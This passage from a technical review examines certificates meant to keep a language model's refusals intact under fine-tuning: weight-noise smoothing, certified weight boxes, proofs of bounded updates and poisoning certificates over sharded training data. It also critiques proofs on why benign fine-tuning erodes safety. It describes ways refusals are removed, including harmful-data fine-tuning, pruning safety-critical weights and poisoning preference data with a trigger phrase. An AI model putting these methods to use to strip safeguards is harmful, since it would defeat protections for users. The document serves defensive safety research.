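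Chen and colleagues also give 0.01 as the size of a "guaranteed region", without defining what is guaranteed there. With the numbers in their example, the bound at that distance is 0.02, which is nearly vacuous. Two other readings would make the guarantee more meaningful, but the paper doesn't say whether it intends either. The figure could assume σ = 0.03, the largest of the paper's three noise scales, which would give a bound of 0.83 at 0.01. Or it might describe the best possible outcome of their sampling, since 100,000 noisy copies without a failure would certify a score of 0.5 up to a distance of 0.0117 when σ is 0.003.

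### How far fine-tuning moves the weights

Chen and colleagues measured the distances between several pairs of models. The table compares them with the radius of 0.0038.

| Change | Length | Multiple of the certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmful data | 0.071 | 18 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, smaller update | 0.25 | 65 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, larger update | 3.14 | 820 |
| An official long-context version | 152 | 40,000 |
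| Random noise with σ = 0.003 | 251 | 65,000 |
| The pair that exceeds the noise | 359 | 93,000 |

All of these changes fall outside the guarantee. For the harmful-data run, the shortest on the list, the formula's lower bound on the smoothed score is below 10⁻¹¹⁰. The more generous "guaranteed region" of 0.01 doesn't cover this run either. This doesn't mean the changed models are unsafe. The long-context version may refuse as reliably as the original, but the theorem can't be used to prove it.

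Chen and colleagues draw a more optimistic comparison, taking the length of the noise, 251, as the size of the basin. They note that common fine-tuning runs stay within it, although one pair on their own list, at 359, does not. (The 251 figure assumes seven billion weights; with 7.6 billion it would be about 262.) The harmful-data run is a more serious problem for the comparison, because it covered less than a three-thousandth of the basin's supposed size, in a direction close to the worst case.

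Noise moves the weights only about σ in any one direction chosen beforehand, so its total length overstates how large a fine-tuning update it covers. The harmful-data run moved the weights by 0.071 in a single direction, or 24 times σ, and the larger Alpaca update moved them about a thousand times σ. This is why the certified radius is only a small multiple of σ.

A developer could not simply use more noise. Certifying a score of 0.5 for an update of length 0.071, starting from a smoothed score of 0.9, would require a σ of 0.055. The two Alpaca updates would require 0.2 and 2.5. Even the smallest of these values is more than twice the typical size of the weights, about 0.02, and no ordinary model would still score 0.9 with that much noise. Larger models tolerate a somewhat higher σ, but the σ required for a typical Alpaca run is tens or hundreds of times what models can tolerate.

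### Why more samples barely help

The radius grows without limit as the smoothed score approaches 1, so a very reliable model could in theory have a large radius. However, a developer can't observe a smoothed score of exactly 1, because testing gives only a lower confidence limit on the score. This limit is calculated with the same Clopper-Pearson method used to draw a conclusion about 90% of directions from 44 harmless ones.

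The method needs binary results. One way to get them is to draw a noisy copy, give it a random prompt from the fixed set, record whether the answer is safe, and repeat with fresh noise. If all n answers are safe, the smoothed score is at least 0.01^(1/n) with 99% confidence. For the 100,000 draws that Chen and colleagues use, the bound is 0.99995. Φ⁻¹(0.99995) is 3.9, so the certified radius for a score of 0.5 is 3.9σ, or 0.0117 with σ = 0.003.

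No result from 100,000 draws could be better than that. Cohen and colleagues met the same ceiling with images, where the share of certified images dropped suddenly to zero at the largest radius that the sample size allowed. Raising it is very expensive:

| Draws, all of them safe | Certified radius | Radius if σ = 0.003 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.9σ | 0.012 |
| 1 million | 4.4σ | 0.013 |
| 1 billion | 5.7σ | 0.017 |
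| 10¹²⁴ | 23.7σ | 0.071 |

The last row shows what it would take to reach the harmful-data run. Because the Gaussian distribution has a thin tail, a flat boundary 23.7σ away would cut off so little of the cloud of noisy copies that no feasible sample would reveal it.

Even the first row requires a lot of computation. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* cites the need for tens or hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input as one reason smoothing is impractical for large models. Adding noise to the weights increases the computation per sample, because each draw requires billions of new random numbers before the model can answer. Testing every copy on all 520 AdvBench requests would require 52 million answers.

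When a model's smoothed score is well below 1, sampling error hardly reduces the radius. If 90,000 of 100,000 answers are safe, the lower confidence limit is 0.898, and using it instead of the observed 0.9 lowers the radius from 0.00384 to 0.00381. More testing would therefore add little, and a developer who wants a much larger radius needs a model that does better under noise or tolerates more of it.

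### A guarantee for the noisy model

The formula describes the average noisy copy before and after the update, not the plain updated model with weights θ + Δ and no noise. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness doesn't yet amount to security, describes the same substitution when the noise is added to inputs. There, the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier built from the original model.

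An artificial example shows how much the smoothed score can differ from the score of the model without noise. Suppose every model within a distance of 200 of θ complied with all harmful requests, and every model further away refused them. Noise with σ = 0.003 puts practically every copy about 251 away from θ. The smoothed score would be 1, and 100,000 draws would produce the best certificate possible for that sample size, although the model without noise refused nothing. A developer would notice this by testing the model at θ without noise. But the model at θ + Δ can't be tested until somebody has fine-tuned it, and the theorem doesn't bound its score without noise.

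The watermark experiments suggest that we can't assume a plain model is at least as safe as its noisy copies, even though noise usually does harm. Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned a watermarked network on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs at the lower learning rate. Afterwards, the plain network gave the intended answer to 9.4% of the trigger images, about what guessing would achieve, while the median noisy copy still scored 100%. The smoothed watermark had lasted far longer than its certificate guaranteed, but the watermark was gone from the plain network, which is the one a thief would use.

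Noisy copies can also score lower than the plain network. Bansal and colleagues tried an attack that retrains the network on its own answers with a penalty on the weights. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the median noisy copy's score to 0% and left the plain network at 27%. So once further training has changed the weights, a high score for either the noisy copies or the plain network doesn't imply a high score for the other.

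A company that hosts a model could close this gap by letting a customer fine-tune the weights and then adding fresh noise to them before each answer. The chance of a safe answer to a randomly chosen test prompt would then be exactly the smoothed score, and the theorem would apply to the deployed system. The company would need to run only one noisy copy per answer, rather than thousands. But the noise could damage the model's other abilities, and the company would have to keep changing the weights in a system designed to load them once and serve many users.

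The publisher of an open-weight model can't ensure that users average over noisy copies of the weights, because whoever downloads the weights decides how to run them. A person who has fine-tuned a model to remove its refusals has no reason to add noise that might bring some of them back.

### Noise on the trainable weights only

Many fine-tuning methods freeze most of the weights, and a certificate doesn't need to cover changes that the method can't make. If only k weights can change, it is enough to add noise to those k, and the same proof and formula hold for every update to them.

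Adding noise only to the trainable weights might allow a larger σ. Rank-16 LoRA on 76 square matrices with 4,096 rows trains about 10 million weights. If a model's tolerance depended only on the total length of the noise, and it could still tolerate a length of 251, σ could rise to 251/√10,000,000, or about 0.08. A smoothed score of 0.9 would then be certified to stay at or above 0.5 within a radius of about 0.1, which is 26 times the old radius and longer than the weight change in the harmful-data run.

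This result is calculated, not measured, and its main assumption is doubtful. Noise of 0.08 is four times the size of a typical weight, so the trainable weights would be almost entirely random. If refusals depend on directions within the trainable weights, the noise in those directions grows with σ no matter how few other weights are noised, so the tolerable σ would stay near 0.003 and the radius near 0.0038. Noise on the most safety-critical weights damages Llama-3's refusals far more than noise on randomly chosen ones, so the radius probably depends as much on which weights are trainable as on how many.

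With LoRA, a radius of 0.1 would limit the change in the entries of the two thin matrices, whereas the distances of 0.071 and 0.25 are differences between full sets of weights. These two lengths have no fixed relation, because multiplying one thin matrix by a constant and dividing the other by it changes the first length but not the second. To find out whether a radius of 0.1 is attainable, someone would have to add noise to the trainable entries alone, measure how much noise the refusals survive, and measure how far real fine-tuning runs move those entries.

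## Certified regions of weights and proofs that an update stayed inside

Smoothing certificates don't cover ordinary fine-tuning because the updates are larger than the certified radius. In *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025), Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues restrict the updates instead. They find a region of weights in which every model provably meets a requirement. After fine-tuning, they move the new weights to the nearest point in that region. The guarantee then holds however large or malicious the proposed update was, but the final model may not have learned everything the fine-tuning was meant to teach.

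### Locally invariant domains

They call such a region a locally invariant domain. Let φ measure how badly a model does on one example, and let δ be the worst average that the developer will accept. A connected region T that contains the original weights θ is a locally invariant domain if, for every θ′ in T,

average of φ(θ′) over the examples ≤ δ

In their experiments φ is an error rate, so δ = 0.1 means at least 90% accuracy everywhere in T. For safety, φ could record whether the model mishandles a harmful prompt, and δ = 0.05 would keep S at 0.95 or above. (The definition concerns all possible examples, so a finite test set needs a correction from Hoeffding's inequality.)

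The single point θ satisfies the definition if the original model does, but it leaves no room for an update, so the aim is to find the largest possible region. Searching over regions of arbitrary shape is too hard, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use boxes, which give each weight its own lowest and highest permitted value. A developer can easily move a model back into a box by resetting any weight that has left its interval to the nearer end.

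### Interval bounds on a small network

Certifying a box requires bounding the outputs of every model in it. Interval bound propagation does this by calculating lower and upper limits for each number in the network, layer by layer.

Take a network with three weights. It multiplies its input by a = 1, applies a ReLU, and multiplies the result by b = 3 to get the score for refusing and by c = 2 to get the score for complying. For an input of 2, the scores are 6 and 4, so the model refuses with a margin of 2. Now let each weight vary by up to 0.1:

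1. The first weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1, so the hidden value lies between 1.8 and 2.2.
2. The score for refusing is at least 2.9 × 1.8 = 5.22.
3. The score for complying is at most 2.1 × 2.2 = 4.62.
4. The margin is at least 5.22 − 4.62 = 0.60, so every model in the box refuses.

If fine-tuning takes the weights to (1.3, 2.4, 2.6), the model complies. Moving them back into the box gives (1.1, 2.9, 2.1), and the model refuses with a margin of 1.76.

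If each weight can vary by 0.2, the same calculation gives a lowest refusal score of 4.48 and a highest compliance score of 5.28, so it can't certify the box. Yet every model in the box still refuses, by a margin of at least 0.96. The calculation used a hidden value of 1.6 for the refusal score and 2.4 for the compliance score, although any one model has a single hidden value. When all three weights can vary by the same amount, interval bounds certify variation up to 0.143, while the true limit is 0.5.

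In a larger network the same arithmetic runs on whole matrices. If a layer has weights W that can vary by up to E, and inputs z that can vary by up to r, its outputs can vary by at most

|W|r + E|z| + Er

around Wz, where the bars make every entry positive. This formula is slightly looser than multiplying the ends of each interval (it gives 5.18 instead of 5.22 in the example), but it is fast. Certifying a box costs at most about four times as much as running the network normally.

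### Enlarging the box

The intervals can have different widths. In the example, if a can vary by e₁ and both b and c by e₂, interval bounds certify the box whenever 5e₁ + 2e₂ is below 1. The table shows the limits for several choices.

| Choice | Limit for a | Limit for b and c | Sum over the three weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal intervals | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.43 |
| Only a can change | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
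| Only b and c can change | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| The true limits | 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

A search that maximised the sum would freeze the first weight, a, even though it actually has more room than the others. Maximising the box's volume instead would let a vary by 0.067 and the other two weights by 0.333.

For real networks, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search by gradient steps on

size of T + λ × (δ − interval bound on the average of φ)

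They alternate between adjusting the box to increase this quantity and adjusting λ, raising it when the bound exceeds δ and lowering it otherwise. (The paper's printed formulas for the two steps have the opposite signs, which would shrink the box.) Accuracy changes in jumps, so the search uses the average probability of the right answer instead. They then calculate the guaranteed accuracy, and only that calculation counts as the certificate.

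In one run, the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that allowed the best performance on the next task had appeared early. The search had enlarged the box by widening the ranges allowed for weights that barely affect the output, while almost freezing those the next task needed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save a series of boxes and let later training use whichever suits it best.

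Knowing something about the next task helps much more. In a test with handwritten digits, accuracy on the second task was 20% with an ordinary box. Using sample data from that task to choose which 82.5% of the weights to freeze raised it to 73%. Without such data, the best result was 39%. A developer who wants a certified model to remain adaptable therefore has to guess which tasks users will want to fine-tune it for.

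The method builds on InterContiNet, which Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues introduced in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (2022). InterContiNet starts with a large box and shrinks it until the guaranteed accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the actual accuracy. With a fraction of 95% and an actual accuracy of 95.3% on pictures of clothing, the guarantee was 90.5%. With a fraction of 5%, accuracy on the first task still stayed above 90% throughout later training, so a weak guarantee doesn't mean the model will do badly.

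### What the experiments certified

Split-MNIST divides the ten handwritten digits into five pairs, which a network learns one after another. In the easiest version, the network is given the pair an image comes from. In a harder version, it classifies the digit only as odd or even, and in the hardest, it chooses among all the digits seen so far. Ordinary training tends to overwrite what the network learned earlier. In Wołczyk and colleagues' tests, ordinary training reached final average accuracies of 96.3%, 64.6% and 19.0% on the three versions, compared with 98.9%, 77.8% and 40.7% for InterContiNet.

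Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified a network with two small convolutional layers and one dense layer, probably a few tens of thousands of weights. Over 100 runs, its accuracy was competitive with that of standard methods that give no guarantee. InterContiNet's boxes often collapsed, leaving little room for new learning. Training on two tasks took 43 seconds, including 13 to find the box. Ordinary training took 16 seconds and InterContiNet took 70.

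Split-CIFAR10 does the same with pairs of photographic classes. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used a ResNet18 here, but after the first task they trained and certified only its final classifier. If that classifier was a single linear layer, as the main text describes it, it had about 5,000 of the network's 11 million weights. On the version where the network only has to decide whether a picture shows an animal, the method was more accurate than the alternatives, but its guaranteed accuracy was lower than the alternatives' actual accuracy.

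In the language experiments, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also certified only a final layer. For hate speech, they took five embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers, and froze their weights. They then trained a linear layer on those numbers to separate hateful comments from others in the Jigsaw dataset. After finding boxes that guaranteed a minimum accuracy on Jigsaw, they updated the layer on five other hate-speech datasets. For sentiment, they trained a layer to label English texts as negative, neutral or positive, then updated it on other languages.

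Both experiments produced non-trivial guarantees. On hate speech, staying inside the box sometimes slightly reduced accuracy on the new dataset. On sentiment, accuracy with three of the embedding models was comparable to that of an established method without guarantees, and occasionally better.

The paper doesn't state how wide the certified layers were. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, one of the models used, produces 3,072 numbers per text by default. A linear layer on top of it has 6,146 weights for two classes and 9,219 for three, which is a tiny fraction of the weights in a chat model. The guarantee is relevant to a moderation filter built on a frozen model, but it does not cover a chat model's refusals, which depend on all of the model's layers and on many tokens in a row.

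### Why the early layers freeze

Interval arithmetic bounds each number separately, so it loses the relationships between them. Suppose two hidden units always have the same value and the network subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but if each unit can vary by up to 0.1 in either direction, interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2, and later layers amplify this error.

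*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) measures this looseness as the ratio of the narrowest correct interval to the calculated one. It proves that in linear networks with random initial weights, this ratio shrinks polynomially with width and exponentially with depth. In a wide layer, positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, but interval arithmetic adds their absolute values. With Gaussian weights and 4,096 units per layer, the calculated interval is about 50 times too wide after two layers, and each further layer multiplies that factor by about 50. After 32 layers, it would be about 10⁵³ times too wide.

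Mao and colleagues studied boxes of inputs, but the same thing happens to boxes of weights. An interval on an early weight becomes an interval on a hidden unit, which then passes through all the later layers, while an interval on a last-layer weight passes through none. A search for a large box therefore widens the intervals on the last layers and leaves the early weights nearly fixed, as the three-weight network showed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that the early layers become effectively frozen in a deep enough network. The layer-product bounds weaken with depth for a similar reason.

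Mao and colleagues found that training networks on their own interval bounds made the bounds much tighter, while ordinary training barely tightened them. The networks trained on their bounds were less accurate on ordinary inputs.

Even for one linear layer, the guarantee for a whole dataset can be loose. The intervals are exact for each text separately, but the weights that do worst on one text may get another right. The calculation counts every text that some model in the box gets wrong, even if no single model gets them all wrong.

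An exact method would avoid these losses, but the exact problem is very hard in general. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proved that deciding whether any weights in a box produce a given kind of output is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Computer scientists believe this is harder than NP-complete problems. The problem is this hard even for networks without activation functions, because the unknown weights of successive layers multiply one another. For those networks, it becomes easy if the weights are fixed and only the input varies. The result concerns the worst case, so particular networks may still be easy to check.

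The shape of the region imposes another limit, which better bounds wouldn't remove. A box has no single radius, because it can hold a long update spread over many weights while excluding a short one concentrated in a few. Chen and colleagues' larger Alpaca update averages 0.000036 per weight across 7.6 billion weights. A box that let every weight vary by 0.001 would probably contain most of that update, and also most of their harmful-data run, which averages less than a millionth per weight. If such a run breaks refusals, no correct method could certify the box as safe.

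A useful region would have to be narrow in the directions that harmful training moves the weights and wide in the others, but a box can be narrow only along individual weights. The framework also allows zonotopes, which are box-like shapes with slanted sides, but the experiments used boxes.

### Who checks the update

The guarantee holds only if someone moves the fine-tuned weights back into the region. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can do this itself, but the publisher of an open-weight model can't make strangers do it. Other businesses fine-tune a published model, keep the new weights secret, and need to convince a regulator or platform that the weights stayed within an agreed limit.

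In *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) designed cryptographic proofs that a fine-tuning update stayed within a set limit. The limit can be on the update's norm, its rank, or the number of weights it changes. The publisher and the fine-tuner each release a commitment, a short code that fixes their weights without revealing them. The fine-tuner then gives a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the checker that the update obeys the limit and reveals nothing else about it.

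For the norm limit ε, the check uses random projections:

1. The protocol assigns a random plus or minus sign to every weight.
2. The fine-tuner adds up the entries of the update Δ with those signs. The total, z, averages zero over the choice of signs and has a standard deviation equal to ‖Δ‖, so a long update usually gives a large total.
3. The fine-tuner commits to z and proves that it came from the committed weights and lies within a threshold.
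4. They repeat this with fresh signs, 40 times in the experiments.

The checker's work doesn't grow with the size of the weight matrix. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, the fine-tuner needed 19 seconds to produce a 67-kilobyte proof, and checking it took 0.39 milliseconds. A general-purpose proof system took about 11 hours to produce the same kind of proof. Shang and colleagues also tested all three limits on GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights. The proofs took 6.2 minutes to produce and 10.5 milliseconds to check, and totalled 1.7 megabytes. These times come from a prototype that simulated part of the cryptography.

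However, the norm check has a flaw. Shang and colleagues' theorem states that an accepted update is very unlikely to be longer than about 1.35ε at their settings. The proof uses an inequality showing that large totals are rare, but it needs one showing that small totals are rare. The paper's formula gives a threshold of 4.4ε, and an update that changes a single weight by 4.4ε always passes because its total is always plus or minus 4.4ε.

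Updates spread over many weights are also a problem, because at that threshold one of length 1.5ε should pass about 87% of the time. Shang and colleagues report that the protocol rejected 498 of 500 such updates, so the prototype presumably used a different test from the one in the text. Averaging the squares of the totals would be a better check, because the expected square is ‖Δ‖² for every update.

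Even a flawless check would show only that the update obeys the limit. Shang and colleagues state that their method constrains how the weights change, not how the model behaves. To conclude that the model is still safe, the checker also needs a certificate that the model stays safe under every update within the limit. In the GPT-2 test, the norm limit was 3.0 for each of 24 matrices. Chen and colleagues' harmful-data run, with a total length of 0.071, would have passed a limit of that size. The rank and sparsity limits do not bound the size of the change.

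A norm limit backed by the smoothing certificate would exclude almost all fine-tuning. A locally invariant domain allows larger updates, but proving that a hidden model lies inside a box requires checking every weight against its own interval, and none of the three protocols does this. A general-purpose proof would probably be feasible for a final layer with a few thousand weights.

### Certificates over training data

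Another kind of certificate assumes a limit on how much an attacker can change the training data, but no limit on how much the weights can change. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) calculates how many training examples an attacker would have to add, remove or alter to change what a language model writes.

They divide the training data into separate parts, called shards, and train one model on each. The models then vote on every token. Changing one example affects one shard and therefore at most one vote, even if it ruins that model completely. If the leading token has V₁ votes and the next has V₂, the result survives k changed examples as long as

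V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1

because each change can take a vote from the leader and give it to its rival.

Ghitu and Wicker distinguish stability (no token changes) from validity (the attacker can't produce a particular harmful text). Suppose 20 models cast 10 votes for one harmless token, 6 for another and 4 for a harmful one. Changing two votes can produce a tie between the harmless tokens, so the answer is certifiably stable against only one changed example. But an attacker would need to change four votes to put the harmful token in the lead.

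In their first experiment, they divided 50,000 examples into 500 shards and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a model with about one billion weights, on each shard to choose the right software tool for a request. For the median request, an attacker would have to corrupt at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system call a different tool. The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. Running all 500 models in turn on one GPU took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model.

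The second experiment used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer the better one. The data were Anthropic's public comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, divided into 20 shards. The table gives the results for OLMo-1B with simple voting.

| What the certificate guarantees | 1 changed example | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token stays the same (share of prompts) | 94.6% | 70.2% | 45.5% |
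| Unchanged tokens at the start of the answer (average) | 6.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| First token of the harmful answer can't win (share of prompts) | 100% | 99.1% | 54.8% |
| Tokens before the harmful answer can continue (average) | 20.8 | 19.3 | 9.2 |

The most that 20 voters can certify for stability is nine, which requires a unanimous vote. The last two rows cover only one specific harmful answer per prompt, so the model could still give the same advice in different words.

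In practice the vote also resisted much larger attacks. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data so that a trigger phrase would make the model mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla. The attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against a single model but less than 6% against the 20 voters.

They conclude that supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, is substantially more secure than preference training with DPO. The experiments don't support this well. The supervised system had 500 voters and chose among 150 tools, while the preference-trained ones had 20 voters and wrote free text. The largest possible radius is about 250 with 500 voters and about 10 with 20, so the certified numbers would differ greatly even if the training methods were equally secure. A fair comparison would use the same model, task and number of shards for both.

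These certificates assume that the original model is clean, that the operator trains every shard honestly, and that users receive the vote of the whole group. They protect a developer who collects training data from untrusted sources, but not a finished model that someone downloads and trains further.

Certificates over data and over weights can be combined. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) calculates a region containing every set of weights that training could reach if an attacker altered a limited part of the data. It assumes the starting weights and the order of the examples are fixed. If that region lay inside a locally invariant domain, the trained model would meet the requirement whatever the attacker did within the limit, and nobody would have to adjust its weights afterwards.

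## Why fine-tuning does not act like random noise

Worst-case certificates are calculated as if an attacker had chosen the fine-tuning run. This would be needlessly strict for a developer who trains on ordinary data if such training disturbed refusals no more than random noise does. Chen and colleagues conjecture that noise is indeed an upper bound on the harm from benign fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues disagree, arguing that gradient descent, which trains a model by repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce the training loss, turns towards the sensitive directions even when it starts at right angles to them.

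### The case for noise as an upper bound

Chen and colleagues reason that benign training is meant to improve a model, so it should damage existing abilities less than random noise does. Their best example is the official long-context version of Qwen2.5-7B. Its weights are a distance of 152 from the original's, about fifty times as far as the larger Alpaca run moved them. Yet along the line between the two models, safety holds up about as well as it does along random directions. They also expect less damage in larger models, because these have wider basins and because, in one theory of very wide networks, the weights barely have to change for the network to learn a new task.

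The conjecture is narrower than it sounds, because Chen and colleagues use "benign" to mean data similar to the model's original training data. They put Alpaca in a separate category, "normal". Few customers have data like the original. A developer extending its own model may well train on refusals again, in which case the training objective itself protects them.

The argument from wide networks also has a gap. In that theory, the network learns the new task through a tiny change in its weights, so a tiny change is enough to alter its answers. The theory does not imply that its answers to harmful requests stay the same.

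The paper's own measurements count against the bound. Chen and colleagues pre-trained a 127-million-weight version of GPT-2, fine-tuned it on C4 (a collection of web text), and measured how badly it then predicted its original training text. The error, a negative log-likelihood, started at 3.05. It rose to 4.90 after a fine-tuning update of length 1.1, but only to 4.62 after random noise of length 280. If the units in the paper's table are right, fine-tuning did more damage than noise about 250 times as long.

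There is more support for a weaker claim, that models which withstand noise also tend to forget less in fine-tuning. Of six versions of the small GPT-2, the one trained with noise in its weights degraded least under the strongest noise and after the longest C4 update. But a version trained with mild dropout, which adds noise to the activations, withstood weight noise better than the standard version (4.97 against 7.41, where lower is better) and did worse after fine-tuning on C4 (10.42 against 8.53).

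The length of a weight change is a poor guide to how much it weakens refusal, because noise moves the weights only about σ along any one direction chosen before the noise is drawn. In Qwen2.5-7B, noise with σ = 0.003 is 80 times as long as the larger Alpaca update. But if a thousandth of the update's length lies along a direction that breaks refusal, the update moves the weights as far in that direction as the noise does.

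### What the Fisher matrix measures

To say which directions break refusals, Springer and colleagues use the Fisher information matrix F. It measures how much a model's answer probabilities change when its weights do. For a given prompt and answer, let s be the gradient of the answer's log-probability, a vector with one entry per weight that gives the rate at which changing the weight makes the answer more likely. Then

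F = average of s sᵀ

over the prompts and over answers that the model itself would give. For a short update Δ, the quantity ½ΔᵀFΔ is approximately the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new answers, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

Suppose the toy model with two weights now picks its answer at random, with the margin of 5 as the log-odds of refusing, so it refuses 99.3% of the time. Its Fisher matrix has a curvature of 0.17 along the worst-case direction, (−0.6, 0.8), and zero along (0.8, 0.6), where both scores rise together. The sensitive subspace is therefore the line along (−0.6, 0.8).

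Curvature also depends on how likely the model is to refuse. If the toy model's weights were changed so that refusing and complying were equally likely, the curvature along the same line would be 6.25, nearly forty times as high. Low Fisher curvature can therefore mean that the model's probability of refusing is close to 1.

### The evidence from pruning

The best-known evidence that refusals depend on a small part of a model comes from Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. To estimate how much the loss would change if a weight were zero, they multiplied each weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to it. They did this separately for refusals of AdvBench requests and for ordinary Alpaca answers, then zeroed the weights that ranked high only for refusals.

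Wei and colleagues removed under 3% of the weights of Llama-2-7B-chat, choosing those that ranked high in importance for refusals but not for other answers. The attack success rate rose from 0 to over 90%, while average accuracy on six general tests fell from 58% but stayed above 50%. When they instead removed the weights that ranked highest for refusals, regardless of their importance for other answers, the model also stopped refusing, but its accuracy fell to about 35%. Evidently, many of the weights that matter most for refusing also matter for other tasks.

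The pruning result, which Springer and colleagues take as a sign of a small sensitive subspace, is only indirect evidence for one. Three per cent of seven billion weights is 210 million, and setting that many weights of typical size (about 0.02) to zero is an update with a length of nearly 300. The Fisher matrix describes only short updates. Pruning also identifies a set of weights rather than a set of directions, and a single direction can involve every weight in the model.

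If refusals depended on a fixed set of weights, freezing those weights during fine-tuning ought to protect them. Wei and colleagues tried this with Alpaca data:

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

The entries are attack success rates after training. Fine-tuning on fifty everyday examples removed most refusals, even when the two thirds of the weights most important for safety were frozen. Wei and colleagues suggest that training creates new pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism. Training the remaining third may also still change the model along the sensitive directions.

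### The Alignment Instability Condition

The theory of Springer and colleagues concerns fine-tuning that looks safe at first. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning objective at the original weights, and H the matrix of its second derivatives, which gives the change in g as the weights move. Let P be the projection onto the sensitive subspace. The Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

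1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** F has a curvature of at least λ in each of the k sensitive directions, and the curvatures in all other directions add up to at most a small number ε.
2. **Initial orthogonality.** The first gradient barely touches the sensitive subspace: ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
3. **Curvature coupling.** The change in the gradient does reach into it: ‖F^½PHg‖ ≥ γ, for some γ above zero.

The factor F^½ makes movement count for more in directions where safety is more sensitive.

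The drift follows from the same mathematics as a car that starts with no sideways speed but accelerates sideways. Treat training as continuous, with time t. The weights move with velocity −g. As they move, g changes at a rate of −Hg, so their acceleration is Hg. After time t the update is

Δ = −tg + ½t²Hg + an error of order t³

Projecting onto the sensitive subspace removes nearly all of the first term and leaves ½t²PHg, so the displacement within the subspace grows as t². The loss of safety is quadratic in that displacement, so it grows as t⁴. With the definitions above, it comes to γ²t⁴/8.

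An example with two weights, x and y, shows this. Both start at zero. Refusals depend only on y, with a safety loss of 50y², and the fine-tuning objective is −x − xy. At the start, raising x lowers the objective and changing y has no effect on it. Once x is positive, raising y also lowers the objective. Under gradient flow, the exact path is x = sinh t and y = cosh t − 1.

| Time t | x | y | Safety loss |
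|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.005 | 0.0013 |
| 0.2 | 0.201 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.4 | 0.411 | 0.081 | 0.33 |

Each doubling of the time roughly doubles x, quadruples y and multiplies the safety loss by 16. The first gradient has no component along y, so removing its sensitive part would change nothing. A developer would have to keep removing the sensitive part of the gradient throughout training. Springer and colleagues add that the sensitive subspace moves, so the correction would have to follow it.

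### Gaps in the proof

The t⁴ law rests on a lower bound for the safety loss, which has the form

½‖F^½PΔ‖² − C‖Δ‖³

where C is a constant. The first term grows as t⁴. But the whole update gets longer in proportion to t, because training moves steadily along −g, so the subtracted term grows as t³. For small t, t³ is larger than t⁴. With C = 1, the bound in the two-weight example is negative until about t = 0.08, and with C = 10 until about t = 0.8, by which time the short-time approximation is itself doubtful. The appendix subtracts a term of order t³ and then states the t⁴ law for the whole interval, which doesn't follow. A further appendix drops the assumption that the original model is perfectly trained, but keeps the cubic error.

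This gap can't be closed without another assumption, as a small change to the example shows. Keep the fine-tuning objective, and let the safety loss be

50(y + 1 − √(1 + x²))²

At the starting point, this safety loss has the same curvatures as before, 100 along y and zero along x, so all three parts of the condition hold. It is the Kullback-Leibler divergence for a model whose answer is a number drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of ten times the bracketed expression. The weights follow the same path, and y still grows as t², but the safety loss stays at exactly zero because cosh t = √(1 + sinh² t). The safe weights form a curve, and training moves along it.

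The sensitive direction turns as the weights move, and here it turns just fast enough to cancel the drift. Springer and colleagues account for turning in an appendix by adding a term −ρt² to the bound on the drift, where ρ reflects how fast the subspace turns. They require γ to be larger than ρ, though their inequality actually needs γ to be larger than 2ρ. In the valley ρ is about 20 and γ is 10, so this requirement rules the example out. The effect of turning is of the same order as the drift and can cancel it, but in the main text they describe it as a matter of constant factors and lower-order corrections. If the valley curved half as sharply, about a quarter of the predicted loss would remain and the t⁴ law would hold. The law is plausible where the subspace turns slowly, though a proof would still have to deal with the cubic error.

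The second part of the condition causes a smaller problem. It allows a slight initial overlap ε, but the law can't hold from the very start of training unless ε is zero. The overlap moves the weights by up to εt within the sensitive subspace, which at first is more than the t² drift. The drift is certain to overtake this movement only after a time of 2ε√λ₁/γ, where λ₁ is the sharpest curvature (the main theorem leaves out the √λ₁, which its proof includes). If the two movements point the same way, safety loss starts out growing as t², which is worse than the law predicts. If they point in opposite directions, they cancel at some moment. With an initial speed of −0.01 along y, the weights in the first example would return to y = 0 at about t = 0.02.

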